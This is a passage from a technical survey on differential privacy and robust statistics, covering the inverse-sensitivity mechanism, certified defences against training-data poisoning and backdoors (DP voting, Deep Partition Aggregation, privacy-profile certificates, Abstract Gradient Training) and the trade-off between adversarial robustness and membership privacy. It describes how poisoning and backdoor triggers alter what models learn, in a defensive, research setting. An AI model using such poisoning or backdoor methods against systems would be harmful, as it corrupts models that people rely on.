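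The inverse-sensitivity mechanism goes in the other direction and makes a robust estimator private. For each possible answer t, it counts the smallest number of records that would have to change for the estimator to return t. It then picks t with probability proportional to

e^(−ε · count(t)/2)

This is the exponential mechanism from private threshold learning, with a new score. One person's record can change any count by at most 1, so the mechanism is ε-private for every dataset.

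In an invented example, eleven people are aged 21, 24, 27, 30, 31, 33, 34, 36, 40, 45 and 52, so the median is 33. To make it 30, an attacker has to replace two people, for instance the 45- and 52-year-olds with two 30-year-olds. The table shows how many replacements are needed to move the median to each whole number from 0 to 100, with the probabilities at ε = 1.

| Records to change | Possible answers | Probability of each, % | Total, % |
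|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 31, 32, 34 | 5.6 | 16.8 |
| 2 | 30, 35, 36 | 3.4 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 27–29, 37–40 | 2.1 | 14.4 |
| 4 | 24–26, 41–45 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 21–23, 46–52 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 0–20, 53–100 | 0.5 | 31.7 |

Eleven people are too few because, although each absurd answer is unlikely, there are 69 of them, and the mechanism returns one of them almost a third of the time. If nine people have each of these ages, the counts grow with the size of the dataset, and the mechanism returns exactly 33 with probability 80% and a number from 31 to 34 with probability 99.8%.

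The mechanism's accuracy also depends on the range of allowed values. If the eleven people's ages could be any whole number up to a million, the mechanism would return a number outside the data more than 99.9% of the time. This is the same obstacle as in private threshold learning, because any accurate estimate of the median solves the interior point problem.

*Unifying Laplace Mechanism with Instance Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that this mechanism uniformly outperforms smooth sensitivity. Smooth sensitivity is an older method that adds noise in proportion to a smoothed measure of how much one record can change the answer on the given dataset.

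### Two theorems

The mechanism works with any robust estimator, not only the median used in the example. Two groups independently proved this at about the same time. When the answer can vary continuously, both count the changes needed to bring the estimator within a small distance α₀ of t, rather than exactly to t.

Asi and colleagues start from an estimator that returns d numbers, always within distance R of the origin. Suppose that, with probability 1 − β, its error stays below α even if an attacker replaces a fraction τ of the records. If α₀ ≤ α and

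τ ≥ 2 · (d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / (nε)

then the inverse-sensitivity mechanism is ε-private and its error is at most 4α with probability at least 1 − 2β.

The proof compares the number of bad answers with their low probabilities, as in the table. The volume of all allowed answers is at most (R/α₀ + 1)^d times the volume of the good answers near the estimate. An answer that takes more than nτ changes to reach has its probability reduced by a factor of at least e^(εnτ/2). The condition on τ makes this reduction outweigh the difference in volume, so the mechanism almost always returns an answer reachable with at most nτ changes. By robustness, all such answers are close to the true mean.

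*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar theorem that accounts for how the error grows as an attacker corrupts more records. When the error grows slowly, the attacker can force fewer bad answers with a given number of corrupted records, so the estimator needs less data.

For the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and a true mean within R of the origin, Asi and colleagues obtain an error of the order of

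√((d + ln(1/β))/n) + (d · ln(Rn/d) + ln(1/β))/(nε)

Without privacy, only the square-root term would remain. The rest is the error that privacy adds. Ignoring logarithms, it is about the extra error a robust estimator would have if an attacker had corrupted d/ε records, which is 1,000 records for 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1. If n is well above d/ε², here 10,000, the ordinary sampling error is larger and privacy adds relatively little.

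The table gives the number of records needed for an error of α, omitting constants and smaller factors. The example uses d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 0.1, R = 1,000,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Guarantee | Records needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | d/α² | 10,000 |
| Pure DP, earlier polynomial-time method | d/(α²ε) + d · ln R/ε | 114,000 |
| Pure DP, Hopkins and colleagues | d/α² + d/(αε) + d · ln R/ε | 34,000 |
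| Approximate DP, Hopkins and colleagues | d/α² + d/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε | 20,000 |

Under approximate DP, the range R no longer matters. But the robust estimator must then meet a stricter condition, because privacy must also hold on data that no Gaussian would produce. Hopkins and colleagues require that on any dataset, the estimator either returns no estimate or returns one that barely moves when a limited number of data points change. Asi and colleagues instead first run a propose-test-release step, which privately checks that the dataset is many changes away from any dataset on which the estimator would be unstable.

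### How close the equivalence is

Asi and colleagues combine the two directions into an equivalence for estimating a single number. The lowest error an ε-private estimator can achieve equals, up to a constant factor, the lowest error any estimator can achieve when a fraction of about ln(n)/(nε) of the records is corrupted. The result requires the true value to lie in a known range, and the failure probabilities differ slightly between the private and robust estimators.

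In d dimensions, the general argument leaves a gap of up to a factor of d. The gap disappears for the Gaussian mean with ordinary (ℓ2) error, but Hopkins and colleagues show that it doesn't when only the largest error in any single coordinate counts. In that case, their general theorem requires about d/(αε) extra records for privacy at error α. Analysing which wrong answers an attacker can actually produce reduces this to about d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε), although the separate term for the range R remains. Even for a good robust estimator, a proof that uses only its robustness therefore doesn't always lead to the best private estimator.

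The constants are also large. In the proof by Asi and colleagues, the constant in front of the Gaussian error is at least 168, and the theorem applies only if the resulting bound is at most 1. In 100 dimensions, this requires at least 2.8 million records. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales but is of little use for a dataset of 10,000 records.

### Running time

The counts for the median can be found by sorting the data, but for most other estimators every known way to compute them requires searching through an extremely large number of altered datasets, even when the estimator is fast to compute.

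Hopkins and colleagues use the sum-of-squares method to replace the search for Gaussian data with a large but solvable convex optimisation problem. Their estimator for the mean runs in polynomial time and needs about as many records as the exponential-time one in the table. It is both private and robust, and its error grows by only about η when an attacker corrupts a small fraction η of the data. However, such optimisation problems still take far too long to solve for large datasets.

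Some of the extra error of fast private algorithms may be unavoidable. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, study how closely a private algorithm can match the ordinary average of clean Gaussian data. They apply the reduction to an estimator that recovers this average from corrupted records, even though the average itself is not robust. With unlimited computing time, pure DP adds an error of about d/(εn). Their polynomial-time version adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)) or so. For d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, the extra error is 0.01 with unlimited time and 0.04 in polynomial time, both well below the sampling error of 0.1. They also give evidence, based on a heuristic that has predicted the limits of fast algorithms on other statistical problems, that no fast algorithm can do much better at very small failure probabilities.

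A simpler approach needs more data but less computing time. An analyst splits the dataset into blocks, runs an ordinary estimator on each and combines the results privately. This typically takes about ln(1/δ)/ε blocks, or 14 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and every block must be large enough for a decent estimate. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (Brown, Linder and colleagues, 2026) improves on this for single-number statistics that never decrease when someone adds a record. It cuts the data needed by a factor of t, but the computing time grows exponentially with t. The paper also proves that any method that treats the statistic as a black box needs about this much time for the same saving in data.

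*Computationally tractable robust differentially private mean estimation* (Ramsay, 2026) proposes a practical estimator called the "balloon mean". It starts with a ball large enough to contain the true mean, pulls every record outside the ball back to its surface, and takes a noisy average. It then privately inflates a new ball around that average until the ball holds a chosen share of the data, and repeats. With 10,000 records and a ball of radius 20, changing one record can move the average by at most 0.004, so little noise is needed. In simulations, the balloon mean often beat other private estimators on contaminated data. It satisfies a form of DP that limits the Rényi divergence at every order. The accuracy proof assumes a known covariance and uncorrupted data with an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian.

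### The distance to deep networks

These theorems do not extend to the parameters of a deep network. The error that privacy adds, about d/(nε), has to be well below 1 for the estimate to be useful. The CIFAR-10 network for which Lampert and colleagues proved a generalisation bound had d = 13.2 million parameters and n = 50,000 training images, so this error would be about 264 at ε = 1. There is also no single true set of parameters to estimate, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but not the predictions. Finally, scoring a candidate network would require finding the smallest change to the training images that makes training produce exactly that network.

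DP-SGD instead estimates the mean gradient at each step, and clipping limits the effect of outliers on that estimate, much as the ball does in Ramsay's method. This does not guarantee that the final parameters are close to any ideal ones. But group privacy applies to every private algorithm, including DP-SGD, so it also bounds how much changing a few training records can affect a network's predictions. That bound can certify the predictions against poisoned training data.

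## Certifying a model against poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training records to change what a model learns. The attacker may want to make the model useless in general or wrong on a particular input. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger. A lane-detection system with a backdoor might misread the road markings whenever a traffic cone is in view.

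A poisoning certificate proves that the model's answer on one test input would be the same after any R changes to the training set. Certified accuracy here is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with such a certificate. It assumes that the attacker can choose a different set of R changes for each test input, so an attacker who must use one poisoned dataset against many inputs may do less damage than the certified accuracy allows for.

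### A certificate from differential privacy

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proposed differential privacy as a general defence against poisoning. The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm but not the random noise, and wants to minimise a non-negative objective, such as the distance between the trained model and a target model. If the learner is ε-private, changing k records cannot reduce the objective's expected value below e^(−kε) times its original value. At ε = 0.5, an attacker must change at least five records to cut the expected value to a tenth.

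The same argument gives a certificate for a single prediction. Suppose we train many models with fresh randomness and return the label that they give most often. Let p₁ be the probability that a trained model gives this label, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. By group privacy, k changed records can lower p₁ and raise p₂ by a factor of at most e^(kε) each. As in the PixelDP condition, the winner stays ahead if p₁ > e^(2kε) · p₂, which means

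k < ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε)

If, for illustration, p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the right side is ln 18 ≈ 2.89, so the certificate covers two records.

A smaller ε does not always help, because more noise also makes the vote closer. If we halve ε to 0.25 and the vote narrows to 0.5 against 0.3, the certificate covers only one record. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) found this effect in experiments where many users jointly trained a model. More privacy gave a stronger bound on the attacker's cost, but it did not always give a stronger certified prediction.

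Under approximate DP, the bound of Ma and colleagues no longer rules out an attack in which someone who poisons enough records reduces the quantity they are trying to minimise to zero. Their own attacks on private learners worked once the attacker could poison enough records, but did less damage than the bound permits, so either better attacks exist or the bound is loose.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

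Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the first certificate against general poisoning that works with deep networks. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) needs no noise:

1. Compute a hash of each training record, a number that depends only on the record's content, and use it to assign the record to one of N partitions.
2. Train one base classifier on each partition, with a fixed random seed and the records in sorted order.
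3. Return the label that gets the most votes from the base classifiers.

Adding or removing a record changes one partition, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the winner and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer survives

R = (n₁ − n₂)/2

changes, rounded down, after adding one to n₂ if a tie would go to the runner-up. A vote of 90 to 5 among 100 classifiers covers 42 changes, which in the worst case leave the vote at 48 to 47. Replacing a record counts as a removal and an insertion, and these may affect two different partitions, so the same vote covers only 21 replacements.

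The hash is needed because, if records were assigned by position, an attacker who deleted the first record would move all later records up one place and could change every partition.

The vote shares are the same as in the DP example, but DPA's certificate covers 42 changes instead of 2. Each change shifts a vote share in DPA by at most 0.01, whereas under pure DP it can multiply the runner-up's probability by e^0.5, or 1.65. DPA also counts its votes exactly, so the certificate has no sampling error. But DPA gives hardly any privacy. Publishing one of its 100 base classifiers, chosen at random, is (0, 0.01)-private, but the one classifier that used a given record may reveal it completely.

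Partitioning leaves each classifier with little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows the largest number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Dataset | Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy of one classifier, % | Accuracy of the vote, % | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
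| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2 | 44.5 | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

A certificate can cover at most half as many changes as there are partitions, so large certificates need many partitions. Using many partitions works well on MNIST, where 20 images are enough to learn something useful. On CIFAR-10, even 50 partitions reduce accuracy to 70%, while networks trained on the whole dataset routinely exceed 90%. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is right less than half the time.

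Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels. Each base classifier can then learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own partition. With 1,000 partitions, this version of DPA classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and half of the test images were certified to be classified correctly even with 392 flipped labels. On MNIST, with 3,000 partitions, the same guarantee held for 645 flipped labels.

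Later methods keep the vote but change how the classifiers share data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each record in several base classifiers and obtains larger certificates. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient base learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from learners that need fewer examples, rather than from further changes to how the classifiers share data.

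DPA also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger does not fool a classifier trained on clean data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The certificate for an image with a trigger shows that poisoning cannot change the classifier's answer on that image, but the trigger alone may already have changed it.

### Certificates from the whole privacy profile

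To cover changes to both the training data and the test input, a proof has to combine the randomness in training with the noise added to the test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with privacy profiles, which give the smallest valid δ for every ε. If δ(ε) is the profile for the changes that the attacker may make, the prediction is safe when

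max over ε of e^(−ε) · (p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε) · (1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The left-hand maximum is a lower bound on the winner's probability after the attack. The other maximum is one minus an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. The condition is equivalent to the f-DP test of Lyu and colleagues, because each ε gives a straight line on or below the trade-off curve, and the highest line at each point gives the curve itself.

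Here ε may be negative, which matters for the DP example. For three changed records at ε = 0.5 each, the best choice in both maxima is −1.5. This choice bounds the other labels' total probability above by 0.1 · e^1.5 ≈ 0.45, which leaves the winner at least 0.55. The runner-up can reach only 0.22, so the certificate covers three records. The simple formula covered only two because it divided the winner's probability by e^(kε) instead of bounding the other labels' total probability. PixelDP lost part of its radius for the same reason.

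For DP-SGD, the paper splits an attack of R changes into r₊ additions and r₋ removals and computes a separate profile for each combination. A single profile for all combinations would have to take the largest δ at every ε, and these values could come from different combinations, but a real attacker must choose one. Checking each combination separately therefore gives a certificate at least as strong, and for DP-SGD no stronger one is possible without more information about the network.

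Each record enters a batch with probability γ, so the number of the attacker's records in a batch is random. With a clipping threshold of 1 and noise of standard deviation σ, the worst case at one step is the difficulty of distinguishing

P = Σᵢ Pr[Bin(r₋, γ) = i] · N(i, σ²) and Q = Σⱼ Pr[Bin(r₊, γ) = j] · N(−j, σ²)

where Bin is the binomial distribution and N the normal distribution. Removed records push the original sum one way, and added records push the altered sum the other way.

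Thousands of such steps have no convenient formula for their combined trade-off curve, so a program composes them numerically. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. Losses from successive steps add, so the distribution of the total loss is the convolution of the distributions for the individual steps. The program puts each distribution on a grid in a way that can only overstate the final profile, convolves them, and computes

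δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε − loss))]

This also works when the steps are of different kinds, such as DP-SGD followed by noise on the test image.

The experiments used σ = 3 and batches of about 128 images. The paper reports that, at these settings, each DP-SGD step behaves much like a Gaussian mechanism with standard deviation σ/γ, which gives a quick estimate of what the certificates can cover. Eight passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images take 3,125 steps, and each changed record then adds about 0.048 to the total μ. A vote of 90% to 5% tolerates a μ of up to 1.46, which is 30 additions or removals. With sixteen passes and the same vote, the estimate falls to 21.

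### Changing the training data and the test image together

If the attacker can also move the test image by an ℓ2 distance equal to the standard deviation of the test-time noise, this adds a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1. The squares of the μ's add, so the 90-to-5 vote, now taken over trained models and noisy copies of the image, certifies the prediction against 22 changed training records instead of 30.

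DPA fits the same framework if we treat it as choosing one partition at random. If the noise on the test image has profile δ_test, changes to R of the N partitions give the combined profile

δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_test(ε)

With probability R/N, the attacker has altered the chosen partition and nothing limits the result. Otherwise, the noise on the test image only has to mask changes to that image. In the example, DPA's certificate falls from 42 changes to 20, slightly below DP-SGD's. The formula counts altered partitions, so with Levine and Feizi's hash, replacing one record can again alter two partitions and count twice.

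The framework can also give a stronger guarantee when the attacker may change training images only slightly. Adding noise to those images makes the original and altered versions hard to tell apart even before training starts. If the attacker changes one image by one standard deviation of the noise, the noise multiplies δ(ε) by 0.38.

The experiments fine-tuned ResNet18, an ImageNet-pretrained network with about 11 million parameters. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new analysis of DP-SGD certified more images than earlier accounting based on Rényi DP, which the paper also corrected. Longer training weakened the DP-SGD certificates. The comparisons with DPA used 100 partitions for CIFAR-10 and between 100 and 200 for MNIST. The paper plots certified accuracy against the number of changes for these comparisons but does not say which method is better overall.

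The main stated limitation of the DP-SGD certificate is that estimating p₁ and p₂ requires training many models. The number of models also limits how many changes can be certified. If 100 models all agree on a label, the 99.9% lower bound on p₁ is only 0.933, which covers at most 31 changes under the Gaussian approximation. A thousand unanimous models would raise that limit to 51. DPA also trains many models, but each trains on only a small part of the data, whereas every DP-SGD model trains on all of it. However, the DP-SGD models can be trained in parallel before anyone uses the classifier, and the same models can serve every test image.

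The paper names two further limitations. Certifying R changes means checking R + 1 combinations of additions and removals, and the noise reduces accuracy.

### Bounding every model that training could reach

A single model can be certified without an ensemble if one can bound how far poisoning could move its parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) computes a set containing every parameter vector that training could produce after the allowed changes to the data. The fastest version applies interval propagation to training and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each parameter.

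Suppose a batch of four examples gives gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 6 for a single parameter, so the average is 3. If an attacker can remove one example, the average can be as low as 2 (without the 6) or as high as 3.67 (without the 1). With a step size of 0.1, the parameter after the update lies in an interval of width 0.17. If the attacker can instead replace one example with anything, the change has no limit unless training clips the gradients. Clipping them to between −6 and 6 keeps the average between 0 and 4.25, so the interval has width 0.43.

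At the next step, the gradients depend on a parameter that is known only to within this interval. The program therefore propagates intervals through the network and the gradient calculation, recomputes the range of possible averages and widens the parameter's interval accordingly. After the last step, it runs the test input through the network with an interval for every weight. If the winning label's lowest possible score exceeds every other label's highest, no allowed change to the data can alter the prediction.

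This typically less than doubles the training time. The certificate applies to the model itself and has no sampling error. But it assumes that the clean and poisoned runs use the same initial parameters, data order and training settings.

The intervals also grow quickly. The program uses the worst choice of records for each parameter separately, although a real attacker must choose the same records for all of them. It also lets the attacker choose again in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often need large batches or few passes through the data, and that the intervals are especially loose for classification with many labels.

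### One bound for poisoning, unlearning and privacy

The three uses differ only in the set of changes they allow. For poisoning, the attacker replaces records or alters them within a set distance. A certificate against backdoors must also account for the trigger in the test input, so the program propagates an interval for that input together with the intervals for the weights.

Unlearning means removing a person's data from a trained model, for example to comply with a legal right to be forgotten. Exact unlearning produces the same model as retraining without the data. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two models be statistically close, and a certified method proves a bound on the difference. Abstract Gradient Training leaves the model unchanged and proves that certain predictions would stay the same after retraining without any n records, so it fits neither definition. Sosnin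 and colleagues suggest that a service could stay online while answering only queries with certified predictions, as long as fewer than n people have asked for removal. However, the deleted data would still have influenced the model's parameters.

When individual predictions are published instead of the model, the usual way to protect privacy is to add noise in proportion to a prediction's sensitivity, which is 1 for a yes-or-no answer. But if replacing n training examples cannot change a prediction, its smooth sensitivity is at most e^(−βn), where β can be as large as ε/6. Adding Cauchy noise with scale (6/ε)e^(−βn) then gives ε-DP.

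If replacing up to 15 training records cannot change a prediction, its smooth sensitivity at ε = 2 is at most e^(−5) ≈ 0.007, and the noise scale is 0.02, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary Laplace mechanism. Predictions near the decision boundary get no such reduction in noise, because a single record may change them. The guarantee covers one published prediction, so privacy losses still add up over repeated queries.

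In tests on synthetic clusters, retinal scans and film reviews, this method was nearly as accurate as noise-free prediction at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the usual method needed.

### Experiments with parameter bounds

Intervals are fast to compute but can be very loose. Sosnin and colleagues compared them with mixed-integer programming, which writes the entire training run as one optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for choices such as which record to poison. They tested both methods on a ten-parameter classifier trained on 128 points, where the attacker could flip one label. The intervals took 2.2 seconds to compute and had a total width of 339.7. Mixed-integer programming took 54 minutes and reduced the width to 15.3. Its bounds were exact, since some actual label flip reached each one. With only 128 possible flips, one could instead have trained a model for each,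 but that becomes impossible when the attacker can change many records at once.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) extends this approach to a method that is sound and complete for unmodified training, so it either proves a prediction safe or shows that it is not.

All the larger experiments used intervals. On household electricity data, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units had a useful bound on its error even when the attacker could slightly change every record. Wider and deeper networks had weaker guarantees. For label flips on MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues first reduced each image to 32 numbers. Their certificates took a few seconds, while a DPA ensemble of 3,000 models took about 20 hours. However, DPA gave stronger guarantees at every number of flips tested.

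For the retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to distinguish normal from abnormal images, leaving out the rarest disease. They then fine-tuned only its last layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that disease and might be poisoned. Certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 images per batch could have wrong labels. If the attacker could instead change every pixel value in an image by slightly more than 0.02, certified accuracy fell below that level at about 500 poisoned images per batch. Backdoors were harder to rule out. Even with clean training data, allowing a change of 0.009 per pixel in the test image reduced certified accuracy below 50%.

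They also fine-tuned the dense layers of a network that predicts steering angles from road images, with up to 300 slightly altered labels. The bounds on its error widened rapidly as the allowed change to each label grew.

### What the certificates cover today

The table compares the largest cases. The DP-SGD figure is the estimate from the 90-to-5 vote, and the DPA figures are for 50% certified accuracy.

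| Method | Changes to the training data | Networks tested | Poisoned records covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Insertions and removals | Ensembles of small convolutional networks | 509 of 60,000 (MNIST), 9 of 50,000 (CIFAR-10) |
| DPA with trusted images | Flipped labels | Ensembles with shared features | 645 of 60,000 (MNIST), 392 of 50,000 (CIFAR-10) |
| DP-SGD with privacy profiles | Insertions and removals, with or without a changed test image | ResNet18, 11 million parameters | About 30 of 50,000 |
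| Abstract Gradient Training | Removals, replacements and limited changes to inputs or labels | Small networks, or the last layers of larger ones | About 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 |

Sosnin and colleagues cite a 2019 attack that caused errors of the attacker's choosing by poisoning 1% of the training data, which would be 500 images for CIFAR-10. Certificates against arbitrary insertions cover far fewer than 500 images on CIFAR-10, though they cover close to 1% of the training data on MNIST.

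The experiments with ResNet18, the retinal scans and the steering network all started from a pretrained model. Their certificates cover only the fine-tuning data, so they give no guarantee if an attacker poisoned the much larger pretraining dataset.

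## Combining adversarial robustness with private training

Private training can limit the damage from a few poisoned records, but it does not protect a model against altered test images. A hospital may want a model that resists small changes to a scan and does not reveal whose scans it was trained on. However, adversarial training, the standard method for robustness, can make it easier to tell who was in the training set, and DP-SGD, the standard method for privacy, can produce models that are easier to fool.

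### How robust models expose their training data

Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable around each training image, but much of that stability does not carry over to new images. Suppose a model classifies 95% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 45% of new images. To find out whether an image was in the training set, someone can attack it and guess "member" if the model still returns the right label, and "non-member" otherwise. This test is right for 95% of members and 55% of non-members, so it is right 75% of the time if half of the candidates are members.

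Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested such attacks on CIFAR-10, clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and photographs of 38 people's faces (Yale Face). They measured the model's confidence in the correct label and guessed "member" if it exceeded a threshold. One attack used the original image, and another used an adversarially perturbed version. For models with certified training, a third used the lowest confidence that the verification method could not rule out. They chose the threshold that worked best on the candidates, so the results apply to a well-informed attacker.

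The values in the table are percentages. The "simple guess" column applies the rule from the illustration to the measured accuracies. The certified models use interval propagation during training.

| Dataset | Robust training, ℓ∞ size | Correct under attack, training | Correct under attack, test | Simple guess | Best attack | Best attack on an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 2/255 | 100.0 | 82.2 | 58.9 | 66.5 | 57.4 |
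| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 4/255 | 99.9 | 70.0 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 8/255 | 96.1 | 46.6 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 57.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, 0.1 | 96.9 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 57.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Certified, 0.1 | 82.6 | 78.4 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| Yale Face | Adversarial, 8/255 | 99.0 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 68.8 | 55.9 |
| Yale Face | Certified, 8/255 | 94.4 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 76.1 | 55.9 |

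For the CIFAR-10 model trained at 8/255, the gap in robust accuracy explains nearly all of the attack's success. At 2/255 it explains only about half, because the model is also more confident on training images that it would have classified correctly anyway. Even with unperturbed images, the attack on the 8/255 model succeeded 74.9% of the time, although ordinary accuracy differed by only 13 percentage points between training and test images.

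A robustness certificate does not protect the training data either. On Yale Face, the model with certified training leaked more than the adversarially trained one. On Fashion-MNIST, the certified model leaked less than an ordinary model, but it also fitted its training images poorly, with only 90% accuracy on the unperturbed versions. Song and colleagues then used another certified method to train a model on just 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, few enough for the method to fit. The best attack on this model succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for an ordinary model trained on the same images. The leak therefore seems to come from robustness that holds on the training images but does not generalise, rather than from robustness itself. Robust overfitting widens the gap between training and test robustness late in training, so early stopping presumably reduces the leak as well.

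In a more direct test, 60 CIFAR-10 images were removed from the training set, ten at a time, and the models were retrained. The robust model's confidence on the removed images changed more than the ordinary model's, so individual images had more influence on the robust model.

*Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2020) later found the same trend on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) argues that average success rates can hide large differences in risk between records. In the 2019 experiments, the strongest attack on the robust CIFAR-10 model succeeded between 69% and 91% of the time, depending on the class.

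Differential privacy limits the success rate of every membership attack. An ε-differentially private algorithm could leak as much as the CIFAR-10 model adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 only if ε were at least 1.13. The adversarially trained models have no such guarantee, because their training adds no noise to hide individual records.

### A theory of the privacy cost

He and colleagues try to derive the cost from the size of the gradients. At training step t, let Lₜ be the largest gradient norm that any example can produce in ordinary training, and Lₜᴬ the largest in adversarial training. They define the robustified intensity of that step as

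Iₜ = Lₜᴬ/Lₜ

and the intensity I of a whole run of T steps as the fourth root of the average of Iₜ⁴. Nobody can search all possible examples, so in practice they estimate both maxima from a batch. In their experiments, intensity rose with the size of the training attack and with accuracy under attack.

Replacing one of N training examples changes the average gradient by at most 2Lₜᴬ/N. If the gradient at each step carries Laplace noise of scale b, that step is εₜ-private with

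εₜ = 2LₜIₜ/(Nb)

Composition then makes the whole run (ε, δ)-private with

ε ≈ (2LI/(Nb)) · √(2T · ln(1/δ))

where L is the fourth-power average of the Lₜ. Doubling the intensity doubles this value. From it, they derive a bound on the expected generalisation gap for losses between 0 and M:

M · (1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε))

Neither formula contains the number of parameters, although gradient norms may depend on it. A second bound holds with high probability and shrinks as 1/√N.

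The theory treats the variation in ordinary SGD gradients as noise, although this variation arises only because each batch contains different examples. He and colleagues plotted histograms of individual gradient components and found that the variation resembled a Laplace distribution. But privacy depends on the whole gradient vector and on rare outcomes, which cannot be checked from these histograms. With fixed parameters and a batch of 128 images, only finitely many gradients are possible, whereas Laplace noise would make every gradient possible. Replacing one training image generally makes some of these gradients impossible and creates new ones, so even a single step has no finite ε at δ = 0.

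The comparison with ordinary training also uses the same b for both. If adversarial training increased the gradients' noise and size by the same proportion, the intensity would cancel out and the two bounds would be equal.

Even if the noise were Laplace, the bounds could be too loose to be useful. With invented values of L = 1 and b = 0.01, and with 50,000 images, 80,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, the approximate formula gives ε ≈ 5.4 at intensity 1 and 10.9 at intensity 2. The formula omits a remainder of order 1/N², which also grows with the number of steps. Including it raises ε to about 6.1 and 13.4. In both cases the bound on the generalisation gap is more than 99% of the largest possible loss. He et al. state that the bound shrinks as √(log N)/N, but this assumes a fixed number of steps. If training makes a fixed number of passes through the data, the number of steps grows with N and the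 bound shrinks only as √(log N/N).

A growing upper bound does not prove that leakage grows, since an algorithm with a bound of 13 may leak no more than one with a bound of 6. Membership inference attacks give a lower bound, because a success rate of p rules out any pure-DP guarantee with ε below ln(p/(1 − p)). On CIFAR-10, this lower bound is 0.30 for the ordinary model and 1.13 for the robust one. He and colleagues trained a 34-layer network with adversarial perturbations of up to 10/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and found that membership inference success and the ordinary generalisation gap both increased with intensity. These measurements support a trade-off more strongly than the theorem does.

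DP-SGD removes the difference between the two bounds because it clips every gradient to a length of at most C, whether the gradient comes from an ordinary or an adversarial example. With the same noise and number of steps, adversarial training therefore has the same ε as ordinary training, though the resulting model may be less accurate.

### Whether private training makes models fragile

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same small network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. The private model, with ε below 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, classified 96.5% of ordinary test images correctly, against 99.1% for the non-private one. Under a projected gradient descent attack with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, accuracy fell to 60.9% for the private model and 80.4% for the non-private one, widening the gap from 2.6 points to almost 20. The private model's decision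 boundaries were also about 15% closer to the test images, by a linear estimate.

The private model performed poorly on digits corrupted in ways that no attacker had designed. Adding fog reduced its accuracy to 27.0%, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary model. Averaged over all the corruptions tested, accuracy was 74.7% for the private model and 90.7% for the ordinary one.

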